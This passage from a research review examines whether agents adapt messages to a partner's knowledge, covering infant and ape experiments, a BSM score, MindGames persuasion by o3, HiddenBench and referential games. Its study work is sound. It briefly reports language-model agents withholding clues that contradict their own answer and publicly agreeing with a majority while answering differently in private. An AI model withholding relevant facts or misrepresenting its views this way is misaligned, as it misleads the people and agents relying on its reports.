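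Meng and Hashiya tested each group against chance. By a rough calculation from their figures, the difference between the two groups (66% and 51%) is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than those by Tauzin and colleagues, which each tested the same infants with both kinds of partner.

Infants don't always favour what is new to their partner. Meng and Hashiya describe a 2010 experiment by Liebal and colleagues in which an infant and an adult looked at two pictures together. One picture showed something from a game they had played together, and the other showed something from the infant's play with another adult. By 18 months, the infants tended to point to the picture that recalled the shared game. This behaviour would get a negative BSM score, although the infants were adapting to the adult they were with. The adult could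 see both pictures, so the infants may have had nothing to inform her about.

### Alarm calls in wild apes

Wild chimpanzees and bonobos call when they find a dangerous snake, which can warn companions who have not seen it. In *Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos* (2020), Girard-Buttoz, Surbeck and colleagues put model vipers in the path of five wild communities. Over 41 days of experiments, 52 chimpanzees and 30 bonobos saw a model. The researchers noted whether each ape called and whether any nearby companion had not yet seen the snake.

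With an uninformed companion present, the rate of calling was 60% for chimpanzees and 65% for bonobos, compared with 27% and 18% without one. The difference is large, but it just missed significance (*p* = 0.066) in a statistical model that accounted for the order in which the apes arrived and the time since each had first seen the snake. Among the apes that called, those with uninformed companions did not call significantly more than those without.

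Once one ape had called, other chimpanzees became less likely to call, as expected if the purpose is to inform, while other bonobos became more likely to. Among latecomers, 94% of chimpanzees had heard a call before they reached the snake, compared with 62% of bonobos. Only 13% of chimpanzee latecomers jumped or ran when they saw the snake, compared with 43% of bonobo latecomers, although the first ape to find it was about equally likely to startle in both species.

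Girard-Buttoz and colleagues controlled where the snake was but not which companions knew about it, so other things may have varied along with the companions' knowledge. For example, a companion that has not noticed a snake may walk towards it. Taylor, Adue and colleagues (2024), in *The motivation to inform others*, point out that an experienced chimpanzee might call because it has learned that walking towards a snake ends badly, without considering what the companion knows.

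Calls can also affect how many uninformed companions are present. In *An Audience Effect in Sooty Mangabey Alarm Calling*, Quintero, Touitou and colleagues (2022) showed model snakes to adult monkeys and found that those that called more also had more uninformed companions arrive. They interpret the calls as an attempt to influence the newcomers. But they also report that whenever a monkey called, others came to look, so more calls may have brought more companions.

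Taylor and colleagues tried to remove the influence of past experience by showing chimpanzees a danger that does not exist in their forest, a large mechanical spider. Nine adult males in Uganda each saw it alone. An average of about ten days later, five saw it again with companions nearby, and four saw it alone again. If the calls were only a response to fright, they should have become less common in both groups, because the spider was no longer a surprise.

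The number of males that called rose from two of five to three of five in the group with companions, and fell from three of four to one of four in the group without. These changes are in the expected direction but far from statistically significant. The males with companions also looked at the spider for significantly longer, 18.8 of the 30 seconds after they noticed it, compared with 9.8 seconds for those on their own. Staring at a danger may help others find it, but Taylor and colleagues accept that company may just make a chimpanzee more excited.

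The researchers couldn't assign the males to groups at random, and the group tested without companions was made up of males that were more often alone. These males may have been less sociable to begin with. Even random assignment would not have isolated the effect of knowledge, because the experiment compared males whose companions hadn't seen the spider with males that had no companions. Separating the effect of companions' knowledge from that of their presence would have required a third group, with companions that had already seen the spider.

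Chimpanzees don't always call more just because others are present. *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality* (Schel, Townsend and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier experiment with a moving model snake. According to Taylor and colleagues, that experiment found no difference in calling between chimpanzees that were alone and those in company, and calling depended more on whether close social partners were there.

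### Bonobos pointing to hidden food

Researchers can control conditions much more closely in a laboratory. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, who already knew how to point. A bonobo sat across a table from an experimenter and watched a second person hide food under one of three cups. A barrier stood between the experimenter and the cups while the food was hidden. In half of the main trials, the barrier had a window so the experimenter could see where the food went, and in the other half it was solid.

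The second person then removed the barrier. In both conditions, the experimenter waited ten seconds, looked over the cups twice and said, "Hmm, where is the [item]?" The bonobo could point during this time. The experimenter's behaviour could not reveal whether he knew where the item was, because he acted the same way each time. The conditions differed only in what he could see during the hiding, so this experiment comes closer than the field experiments to changing only the partner's knowledge.

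Each bonobo had 24 trials with an informed partner and 24 with an ignorant one. The odds of pointing were about 3.4 times as high with the ignorant partner (95% confidence interval roughly 1.5 to 8.3). At that ratio, a bonobo that pointed in half of the trials with an ignorant partner would point in about 22% of the trials with an informed one. The bonobos also pointed sooner for the ignorant partner. In both conditions they picked the right cup far more often than chance. In a further test, Nyota pointed more for an ignorant experimenter than for an empty chair, so he was probably not just reaching for the food.

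Three animals is a very small sample. Catherine Crockford, who studies communication in wild apes, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three communicated more to the ignorant partner, and that it would be good to repeat the study with more individuals.

Tauzin (2025) objects in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* that the bonobos may have learned a simpler rule. Before and between the main trials, they had many trials in which the experimenter watched the food being hidden and then gave it to them whether or not they pointed. The trials with a window looked much the same, so a bonobo could have expected to get the food without pointing. When the barrier was solid, the experimenter had to guess, and a bonobo that didn't point got the food in only about a third of the trials. The bonobos could therefore have learned when pointing helped them get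 food without considering what the experimenter had seen.

Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos learned during the experiment. That counts against the part of Tauzin's explanation that depends on rewards during the main trials, but not against the part that depends on what the bonobos learned beforehand. Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept that the bonobos were trying to influence the experimenter but think they could have done so without representing his ignorance.

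In an earlier experiment with great apes, published in 2020, Tauzin and three colleagues found no effect of the partner's knowledge. As in the infant experiments, the good food was behind worse food. The apes used modified points more often when the good food was farther away, but no more often for a person who didn't know where it was than for one who had watched it being hidden.

The two ape experiments measured different things, since one counted how often apes pointed and the other how they pointed. Townrow and Krupenye also argue that in experiments like the earlier one, an ape usually gets food only by pointing clearly, whatever the person knows. If so, the apes had no reason to change their pointing when the person's knowledge changed, and a lack of change doesn't show whether they were tracking that knowledge. The check that Riemer and colleagues apply to games guards against the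 same problem.

### MindGames

In MindGames, a persuasion game for people and language models, the sender chooses which facts to share. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) introduced the game in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* and extended it in 2026.

A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, so there are nine facts about the proposals' effects. The persuader knows all nine, while the target knows five. The target likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each of the three things, and picks the proposal it likes best given what it knows.

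At first, the target prefers a proposal that the persuader doesn't want. If it learns two of the four missing facts, it switches to the persuader's choice. If it also learns the other two, it picks the remaining proposal. In one example, the persuader wants proposal A and the target prefers C. The target likes fast development, safety and public trust, so the persuader should mention that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. If the persuader adds that B increases both development speed and public trust, the target chooses B.

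A version of BSM that scored facts would not detect this difference. The base rate is 4/9, or 0.44, so a persuader scores +0.56 whether it shares only the two helpful facts or all four missing facts, but sharing all four loses the game. To win, a persuader has to consider what the target wants as well as what the target doesn't know.

Random disclosure rarely works. If a persuader draws *n* facts at random from the nine, with repeats allowed, its chance of winning is

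P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [ 1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in square brackets is the chance of then hitting both helpful ones. The result peaks at 7.5% when *n* is 6.

The target in the main experiment is a simple program. It truthfully answers the persuader's questions about its knowledge and preferences but never volunteers information. It accepts every fact it is given, and rhetoric has no effect on it. In one condition, the persuader sees a panel showing the target's knowledge and preferences. In the other, the persuader has no panel and has to ask.

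The panel changes what the sender can see of the partner's state but not the state itself, so it is not a knowledge intervention. It separates the ability to use information about a partner from the ability to find it out. Because the target's knowledge and preferences vary at random between games, a persuader can't do well by always sending the same message.

In the 2025 experiment, o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, won 78% of its games with the panel but did not do significantly better than a 10% baseline without it. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern for OpenAI's later model o3, which won 65% of its games with the panel and 6% without it. The 124 human players won 22% with the panel and 29% without it. Each figure comes from about 200 games.

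The 2026 experiments also included human targets. In one version, the targets role-played someone with assigned preferences and earned a bonus for choosing well. In another, they followed their own opinions.

| Target | Panel with target's state | Games won by people | Games won by o3 | People: questions asked / facts disclosed | o3: questions asked / facts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Shown | 22% | 65% | 3.4 / 2.4 | 3.3 / 4.0 |
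| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% | 6.1 / 2.5 | 4.7 / 5.3 |
| Person, assigned preferences | Shown | 35% | 66% | 1.4 / 1.7 | 2.2 / 3.7 |
| Person, assigned preferences | Hidden | 34% | 51% | 1.6 / 1.9 | 0.4 / 4.4 |
| Person, own opinions | Shown | 54% | 94% | 1.3 / 1.8 | 1.1 / 4.9 |
| Person, own opinions | Hidden | 37% | 43% | 1.3 / 2.6 | 0.6 / 5.1 |

(Questions here means questions about what the target knows or wants.)

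With the panel, o3 clearly chose facts to suit the program it was talking to, since random disclosure could hardly have won two thirds of the games. Without the panel, it disclosed 5.3 facts per game and won about as often as it would have by chance. By the formula above, five random draws would win 7.4% of the time. The human players asked more questions and disclosed about half as many facts.

On average, o3 asked 4.7 questions per game, but they may not have covered everything it needed to know. In the 2025 data, people asked about everything the target knew and wanted in roughly 40% of games, while none of the language models did so in more than 23%. The human players, however, did no better with the panel than without it, which suggests that they found it harder to work out which facts to disclose than to find out about the target.

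Moore and colleagues suggest that people use a causal model of the target's mind, while o3 relies on learned associations. They also list other possible explanations for its failure without the panel. A persuader has to plan several steps ahead, remember the answers and keep track of what the target has learned, and o3 may have struggled with any of these. The program doesn't talk like a person, which may put a model trained on ordinary conversation at a disadvantage. GPT-4o, which classified the messages, may have made mistakes.

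With human targets, o3 won more often than human persuaders did, and the difference was significant when it had the panel. Without the panel, it won 51% of games against people with assigned preferences, although it asked a question in fewer than half of those games. Moore and colleagues checked what the program would have chosen after the same conversations. With the program's choices, o3 would have won only 2% of those games, and human persuaders would also have won 2%.

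People are easier to persuade than the program for several reasons. They often say what they want without being asked, so the persuader has less to find out. When two proposals look equally good, the program sticks with its first choice, while a person may go along with the persuader. When people followed their own opinions, a persuader could also try to change what they cared about. Poor judgment does not explain the difference, since people with assigned preferences never chose worse than the program would have, and in 19% of games they chose better.

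The results with human targets are less certain than those with the program. Moore and colleagues excluded 182 of 413 games in the version with assigned preferences, and 224 of 422 in the version with real opinions, because the targets' first choices didn't match their own preferences. The 94% in the table is 17 of 18 games. Still, a persuader with a cooperative partner can clearly succeed without first finding out what the partner knows, so counting wins can't replace examining the messages.

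o3 came out in April 2025, and its 6% may be a poor guide to the models of late 2026. But separating the two skills remains useful for robots. The robots in the May 2026 household experiment were in the same position as persuaders without the panel, and a BSM score alone can't show whether they failed to work out what their partner had seen or failed to use it.

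## Does a low score show that an agent ignores what its partner knows?

A sender that ignores its partner's knowledge scores about zero on average, as long as it mentions only things it has seen. A score well below zero therefore needs another explanation. The sender may be naming things that nobody has seen, as the robots in the household experiment often did. Or it may be favouring things its partner already knows, which is hard to do consistently without some way of telling what the partner knows.

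### Coordinating over shared objects

Suppose the six familiar objects in the ten-object example include a plate, a bowl, a pan and a jug, all dirty. The quadruped writes that it will fetch the plate and the bowl while the humanoid starts washing the pan and the jug. The humanoid has seen all four objects, so this plan scores −0.40, like the earlier one about the kettle and the sink.

Yet the message suits the humanoid well. It assigns the washing to the only robot that can wash, and it names objects the humanoid can go straight to. If the humanoid had never seen the pan, a sensible quadruped would have added the pan's location or suggested a different job. A knowledge intervention tests for this kind of change in the message when the partner's knowledge changes.

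A sender that picked four of the ten objects at random would name only familiar ones 7% of the time (15 of the 210 possible choices). If a sender named only familiar objects in message after message about different jobs, chance would be a poor explanation. But the sender might still not be tracking its partner's knowledge. A robot that mentions only objects in the room with it would get the same scores if both robots spent most of their time in the kitchen.

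Plans often refer to common ground because the partner has to be able to find the objects mentioned. Confirmations also refer to it because they repeat what the partner has just said. If the humanoid reports that the kettle is on the counter and the quadruped repeats this back, the reply scores −0.40. Pilots read instructions back to air traffic controllers in the same way, because a misheard altitude is dangerous. Corrections usually concern familiar objects too, since a partner that is wrong about where the kettle is has probably seen it somewhere else.

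### People also dwell on what everyone knows

Adults have theory of mind, but they still spend much of a group discussion on facts that everyone already knows. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which a group can find the best option only by pooling facts that individual members hold privately.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups act as a political caucus choosing a candidate. A smaller version with three people and two candidates shows how the task works. Candidate A has four good points and candidate B has three. Everyone knows all three of B's points and one of A's. Each person also knows one other point about A that nobody else knows. Each person therefore knows three points for B and two for A, and prefers B, although A is better.

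In the original experiment, 83% of groups chose the best candidate when every member had the full information, but only 18% did when members had to pool it. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups mentioned more shared facts than private ones, by about two standard deviations. Groups that had to pool their information were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information.

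These results don't mean that people would have negative BSM scores. Shared facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each of three people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact only one of them knows comes up 30% of the time and a fact they all know comes up 66% (1 − 0.7³). Each person chooses at random, so each would score zero on average.

People may also prefer shared facts for social reasons. *Shared Information Bias*, a textbook chapter, points to the wish to reach agreement, which is stronger under time pressure. Other researchers have suggested that people seem more capable when they mention things that others can confirm. Someone who withholds a fact because nobody else can confirm it is considering what the others know, although this doesn't help the group.

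The time a group spends on shared facts may have little effect on the quality of its decisions. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts than private ones, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Lu and colleagues separated coverage, the share of all private facts that come up at least once, from focus, the share of the discussion that is about private facts. Both were associated with better decisions, but coverage more strongly.

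The first term of the BSM formula measures focus. In the example with two candidates, each person knows five facts, one of them private, so a version of BSM that scored facts would have a base rate of 0.20. Someone who mentions the private fact once and shared facts nine times scores 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10. If all three group members do this, the group has everything it needs to choose A. Someone who never mentions the private fact scores −0.20. The two scores are close, but only the second person has withheld a fact the group needs.

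### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave hidden-profile tasks to groups of language models. Their benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. The researchers wrote three, adapted five from experiments with people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents answered it correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20% of the time before discussion, when each agent had only its own share of the facts.

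In one task, four agents choose between a hill, a town beyond a tunnel and a city across a bridge. The facts they share make the hill look worst. One agent also knows that the river is nearly as high as the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck. None of these private facts looks decisive by itself, so an agent could easily conclude that its own isn't worth mentioning.

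Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The best group, made up of Gemini-2.5-Pro agents, reached 67.1%, compared with 98.1% for the same model with full information.

People also found the tasks hard. These are the results for the three tasks that the researchers wrote themselves:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
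|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about half of the gap for people and about a third of it for GPT-4.1.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models fail to consider what others might know but haven't said. To find out where the discussions went wrong, they made every agent disclose all its facts in its first message. On a sample of 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The models could use the private facts once an agent had shared them.

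A low score shows that the facts didn't come up, but not why. Nobody told the agents that they had different information, so they had no way to tell which of their facts were private. Even an agent that understood the available evidence perfectly could only have listed everything it knew, which would score zero. With ordinary cooperative prompts, GPT-4.1 agents reached 20–24% accuracy on the three tasks. Telling them that their information differed raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%.

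A short procedure helped much more. In each of two rounds, every agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summed up the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% on the 18 tasks, although the procedure didn't reveal which facts were private. Poor discussion habits may have limited its agents more than a poor understanding of one another.

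Three follow-ups from 2026 point to different causes. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to consider each other's mental states when communicating and acting. Scores on HiddenBench rose from 67.4 to 75.3 for Qwen3.8-27B and from 71.5 to 79.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This fits the explanation that the agents weren't thinking enough about what the others knew. But the comparison didn't include a prompt that asked for more thought in general, which might have helped as much.

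Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, did not change the agents' private information but added a controller that decides who speaks next and what to ask of them. For example, it might ask the quietest agent for a new fact or ask the one who disagrees most to explain. Average accuracy over 12 models was 83% with the best controller, compared with 26% when the agents took turns in a fixed order. Accuracy fell most when the controller could no longer ask quiet agents for facts.

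The size of this gain is uncertain. Every accuracy reported with a controller corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 45, but not out of 65, so these accuracies may come from fewer tasks than the baseline. Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 38% in the fixed-order discussions, far below the 71.5 that Ruan and colleagues report for it without any special prompt.

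An agent can score low because it chooses which facts to share by whether they support its own answer. In the hidden-profile task in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each agent posted a recommendation and at most one private clue per round. Models that reason before answering mostly shared clues that supported their own answer and withheld clues that pointed elsewhere. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, shared the decisive clues more often but made less use of them. An agent arguing for its own answer can leave out a fact even when it knows that nobody else has it.

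None of these studies reports BSM scores, and the scores would be a poor measure of how badly a group had failed. In the task with the bridge and the tunnel, each agent knows eight facts, one of them private, so the base rate is 0.125. An agent that never mentioned its private fact would score −0.125, which looks only mildly negative even though the omission could keep the group from reaching the right answer.

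### Shorter references

People also adapt to a partner by saying less as they build a shared history. Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs published an experiment in 1986 in which pairs of people matched the same objects over several rounds, and their descriptions became shorter. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in January 2026 with people and with GPT-5.2, a model that can process images.

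One partner, the director, saw pictures of 12 baskets in a certain order. The other, the matcher, had the same 12 pictures plus four others and had to pick out the right ones and put them in the director's order. They communicated by text and played four rounds with the same baskets.

| | 32 human pairs | 18 GPT-5.2 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first round | 80% | 92% |
| Accuracy in the fourth round | over 90% | 77% |
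| Average change in total words per round | −75 | +11 (not significant) |
| Average change in words describing the baskets per round | −37 | −2 (not significant) |

By the third round, one human pair was calling a basket the "scary rodent". Human matchers usually replied with something like "got it", while GPT-5.2 matchers tended to repeat the whole description. GPT-5.2 pairs reused at least as many of their earlier words as human pairs did, but they didn't shorten their long descriptions.

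BSM would not detect this difference. The matcher can see every basket that the director can, so whatever the director names scores zero, regardless of the message's length. The matcher sees 16 baskets, four of which the director can't see, so its base rate is 0.25. A matcher's message that names only the right basket therefore scores −0.25, whether the matcher is a person or GPT-5.2. A program that searches for exact names would also miss descriptions such as "scary rodent".

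The results don't show that language models can't build common ground. Zeng and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning to keep its replies fast. In small follow-ups with reasoning switched on, accuracy in the last round was 92% to 100%, although the pairs were still wordy. Zeng and colleagues also describe another 2026 experiment, in which pairs of AI systems received feedback after every choice for 50 rounds and became more accurate and more consistent in their wording.

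Shorter descriptions do not prove that a speaker is adapting to the partner, because people might shorten them simply through practice. Introducing a new partner halfway through would help to separate the two explanations, since only a speaker who is adapting should go back to longer descriptions.

Even people don't always fit their words to what a partner can see. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) had people name pictures for a simulated speech agent. If both a small and a large bone were in view, calling the target "the small bone" avoided confusion. If only the speaker could see the large one, "the bone" was enough. Participants could tell from the background colour which pictures the agent couldn't see, but they often added "small" when it wasn't needed. The odds that they added it were only about twice as high when the agent could also see the larger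 object. They received no feedback and were talking to a machine, so they had little reason to be careful. Still, a message can reflect the sender's own view even when the sender is able to take the partner's.

### Separating failures from harmless grounding

Some low-scoring messages in the household experiment are much harder to defend than the plan about the washing-up. With the free channel, robots sent repeated status reports and runs of nearly identical BLOCKED messages. In the failed kettle episode, they exchanged seven more messages about the same false claim. They kept reopening a question they had supposedly settled, but did not check whether the answer was true.

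The same model rarely repeated itself on the costed channel, so it could apparently hold back a redundant message when it had a reason to. Repetition on the free channel is still a failure to fit messages to the partner, but it may therefore come from having no incentive to be brief, and doesn't prove that the robots had lost track of what their partner knew.

BSM doesn't detect unshared finds directly because it gives silence no score. A robot that finds the kettle and tells nobody loses nothing. Coverage would detect this. If D* is again the set of things that are both new to the partner and useful to it, then

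coverage = (number of things in D* that the sender mentions at least once) / (number of things in D*)

A robot that mentions the kettle once and then discusses objects its partner already knows about for the rest of the episode could have full coverage and a negative BSM score. To avoid rewarding reports that come too late, a researcher should count only mentions made before the partner finds the object on its own.

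The partner's replies and the sender's own observations help with the other cases:

| What the sender does | Probably harmless if | Probably a failure if |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a plan about familiar objects | It adds a location when its partner hasn't seen an object | It writes the same plan whatever its partner has seen |
| Confirms something | It is answering a new message, and the claim fits what it has seen | Its own observations contradict the claim, or it has already confirmed it |
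| Repeats a report | Its partner hasn't replied or acts as if it missed the report | Its partner has acknowledged the report and nothing has changed since |
| Leaves out a find | Its partner doesn't need the object or is about to see it | Its partner is searching for the object |

Raw counts of repeats can mislead. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), an experiment with human groups on a hidden-profile task, found no significant difference between conditions in how often groups repeated public facts. Groups that send more messages have more chances to repeat themselves, so a fair comparison should use the share of messages that are repeats. This matters for the household experiment, where robots sent far more messages on the free channel.

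A researcher could also ask the sender what it thinks its partner has seen, using a separate query that doesn't affect the episode. Mansuri and colleagues used such private queries to find agents that publicly agreed with the majority but answered differently in private. If a robot keeps reporting where the kettle is, its answer would show whether it has lost track of what its partner knows or is keeping track but not using that information.

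Dongre and Hakkani-Tür don't publish counts of acknowledged repeats or unreported finds. But judging from their transcripts, the low score for status reports on the free channel looks more like a failure than the low score for plans on the costed channel. The low score for plans may partly reflect sensible coordination.

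## Does a high score show that an agent models its partner's knowledge?

A robot that always reports its latest finds can earn a positive BSM score without keeping any record of what its partner knows. Suppose the sender in the ten-object example reports the last four objects it saw. It saw three of them in the laundry room, which its partner has never entered, and the fourth in the hallway, where its partner has been. Three of the four mentions are partner-novel, so the message scores 0.75 − 0.40 = +0.35.

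A sender picking four of the ten objects at random would do at least this well in only 12% of its messages (25 of the 210 possible choices), so a run of such scores would not look like luck. The rule works while the robots search different rooms and fails when they share one. But if the robot writes a fifth of its messages in a shared room, where it names only familiar objects and scores −0.40, and its other messages score +0.35, its average is still +0.20.

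A language-model robot could easily fall into this habit. In Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's set-up, the model often gets a chance to write just after a find, when that find is one of the last things in its prompt.

Other simple rules also score well in the ten-object example:

| Rule | Situation | BSM |
|---|---|---|
| Report the last four objects you saw | Three are in a room the partner has not entered | +0.35 |
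| Say each thing once | The sender has already mentioned five of the six familiar objects, and picks at random from the other five | +0.40 on average |
| Tell anyone who has just arrived what is in the room | The four partner-novel objects are in the room's closed cupboards | +0.60 |
| Answer your partner's questions | The partner asks where the kettle is because it has not seen one | +0.60 |

A robot needs only a list of its own messages to say each thing once. Briefing a partner on arrival requires the robot to notice the partner come in, but not to know where the partner has been.

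Dongre and Hakkani-Tür call a positive score targeted information transfer, but such a score can't show that the sender chose what to say because its partner didn't know it. If the score leaves out ungrounded mentions, the robots on the costed channel may have scored about +0.15, and any of these rules could have produced that score.

### The same dispute about animals

Researchers who study animals have argued about such rules for decades. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* describes an experiment by Brian Hare and colleagues in which a low-ranking chimpanzee saw where food was hidden. It was more likely to approach the food if a dominant rival had not seen the hiding place. The chimpanzee seemed to take account of what its rival knew, but a chimpanzee that avoided any food a dominant animal had been facing would have behaved the same way.

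Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk turned this into a general argument in 2003. Nobody can observe a mental state directly, so an animal that attributes knowledge to a rival must start from something it can perceive, such as which way the rival was facing. It then reasons in two steps:

rival faced the food → rival knows where the food is → rival will go for the food

Another animal could skip the middle step and go straight from the cue to the prediction. Whenever the cue is enough to predict the behaviour, the two animals will act alike, so we can't tell them apart by repeating the experiment with more animals.

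The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that general processes such as attention and memory can produce behaviour that looks like mind-reading. She calls this submentalizing. *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun, 2024) describes an example. People looking at a room with dots on the walls respond faster when a human figure in the room faces all the dots they can see, as if they were registering the figure's point of view. The same thing happens when an arrow replaces the figure, but not when a rectangle does. An arrow can't see anything, so it probably speeds up responses just by directing people's attention.

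One reply is to test animals in situations for which they can't have learned a rule. Researchers can let an animal find out for itself whether it can see through an unfamiliar barrier, and then check whether it expects others to see through it. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that dogs fail such a test. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* reports that ravens did better. After learning to look through a peephole, they guarded their hidden food when the peephole was open and they could hear another raven on the other side. They couldn't see the other raven, so they couldn't have been responding to its eyes or posture.

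The same raven study discusses another reply, from the psychologist Andrew Whiten. Suppose five cues can show that a rival knows about some food, and this knowledge should affect four kinds of behaviour. An animal that learned a separate rule for each pair of cue and behaviour would need 5 × 4 = 20 rules. An animal with a single internal variable, "rival knows", would need only nine links, five from the cues to the variable and four from the variable to the behaviours. More varied results make such a variable more plausible. A sceptic can still say that the variable stands for something like "rival was in a position to interfere" rather than for knowledge.

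*The Social Brain Is Not Enough* quotes the leading great ape researchers Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, who concluded that chimpanzees do more than learn "mindless behavioral rules". They also thought chimpanzees probably don't understand false beliefs. *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* (Emery and Clayton, 2016) still found little consensus after 40 years of research. Girard-Buttoz and colleagues avoid the dispute by leaving open what mechanism produces the apes' alarm calls.

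### Do the replies work for language models?

Situations that are new to a language model are hard to find. The study that started the debate, by David Premack and Guy Woodruff, showed a chimpanzee pictures of people with problems, such as a closed door, and let her choose a picture of a solution, such as a key. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* points out that she might just have associated keys with doors. A language model's training text covers keys and doors, and also many people who left a room and missed what happened next. Fiction alone could have taught the model the rule about telling new arrivals what they missed. The training text also covers one-way mirrors and blindfolds, so the model could pass a barrier test without drawing on experience of its own.

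How much such patterns explain is partly an empirical question. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) examined 41 open-weight models. According to Steele, Wen and Han's summary in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), larger models were more sensitive to what a character would know, and language statistics did not fully explain the same effect in people. Statistics may therefore explain part of the effect, with something else also contributing.

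Language models have done very badly on some varied tests. Sahin and colleagues describe a program that generates false-belief stories with many combinations of people moving objects, leaving and talking. On its hardest stories, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was never right. A model with one general variable for what each character knows should do better. But the program searched for stories that the models would get wrong, both models date from 2024, and adults also fail some altered versions of these tests.

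Whiten's argument from simplicity is also weaker for language models. A chimpanzee has to learn each rule from its own limited experience, so it is a lot to assume that it has learned twenty separate ones. A model with billions of parameters, trained on a large part of the internet, could store thousands. Training may still favour a shared variable because it can serve many purposes, but researchers would have to check whether the model has one.

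Some models do use shallow rules. In one test by Steele and colleagues, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. The model has to complete the sentence "Carol thinks the cup is". Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter Carol saw went first or last. It was partly repeating the last colour mentioned, much as the last-seen reporter names whatever it saw last. The researchers noticed this only because they had randomized the order. Three models with about seven billion parameters got the answers right in either order.

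An agent can also take its answers from the conversation. In a simulation in *Mind or Message?* (2026), each agent talked with a partner and then said what the partner believed about the agent's priorities. These answers matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. The paper concludes that agents use the shared transcript both to judge a partner's priorities and to say what the partner believes about theirs, and that they don't keep an independent model of the partner's private state.

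The agents may have been worse at this than the 72.5% figure suggests. Their answers also matched their own true priority 68.8% of the time. If all three figures cover the same cases, then when the partner was mistaken, the agents correctly identified its belief only 44% to 54% of the time. A robot that relied on the transcript in a household task would also lack information, because its partner doesn't mention most of what it sees.

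### Does theory of mind require an inner model?

Riemer and colleagues define functional theory of mind as a capability, and argue that a capability should be judged by the problem it solves, regardless of how the agent achieves it. An agent could predict its partner just as well by relying on some variable that is perfectly correlated with what the partner is actually considering. They would require an explicit model only if some behaviour were impossible without one. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, methods with and without a model can produce the same range of behaviour.

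The last-seen reporter fails even by this standard because it doesn't adapt to its partner. A robot that briefs new arrivals does respond to its partner, and in a house where new arrivals never know what is in the room, it would do as well as a robot with a detailed partner model. Their performance would differ only if the partner had been in the room before.

A correlation that is perfect in one set of tests may not hold elsewhere. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B played Rock, Paper, Scissors very well against opponents that always made the same move. Riemer and colleagues also paired it with opponents that responded to its own moves, in the style of tit-for-tat. These are the points it lost per round in three games, compared with the simple program that keeps a table of past results:

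| Game against a responsive partner | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Tabular learner |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | 0.906 | 0.224 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 0.045 | 0.468 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4.789 | 0.248 |

(The games have different payoffs, so only the figures in the same row are comparable.)

The language model's method, whatever it was, worked with some partners and failed badly with others. The tabular learner adapted reasonably well in all three games without any concept of a mind. These results support the claim that good behaviour doesn't require an explicit model of the partner. They also show that a good score with one kind of partner is weak evidence of how an agent will do with another.

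Gurney and colleagues take the opposing view that theory of mind means representing what is in other minds. They argue that popular tests may measure only simpler processes, and that language models don't seem to understand why their correct answers are correct. Similarly, Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 lacks the causal model people use in MindGames.

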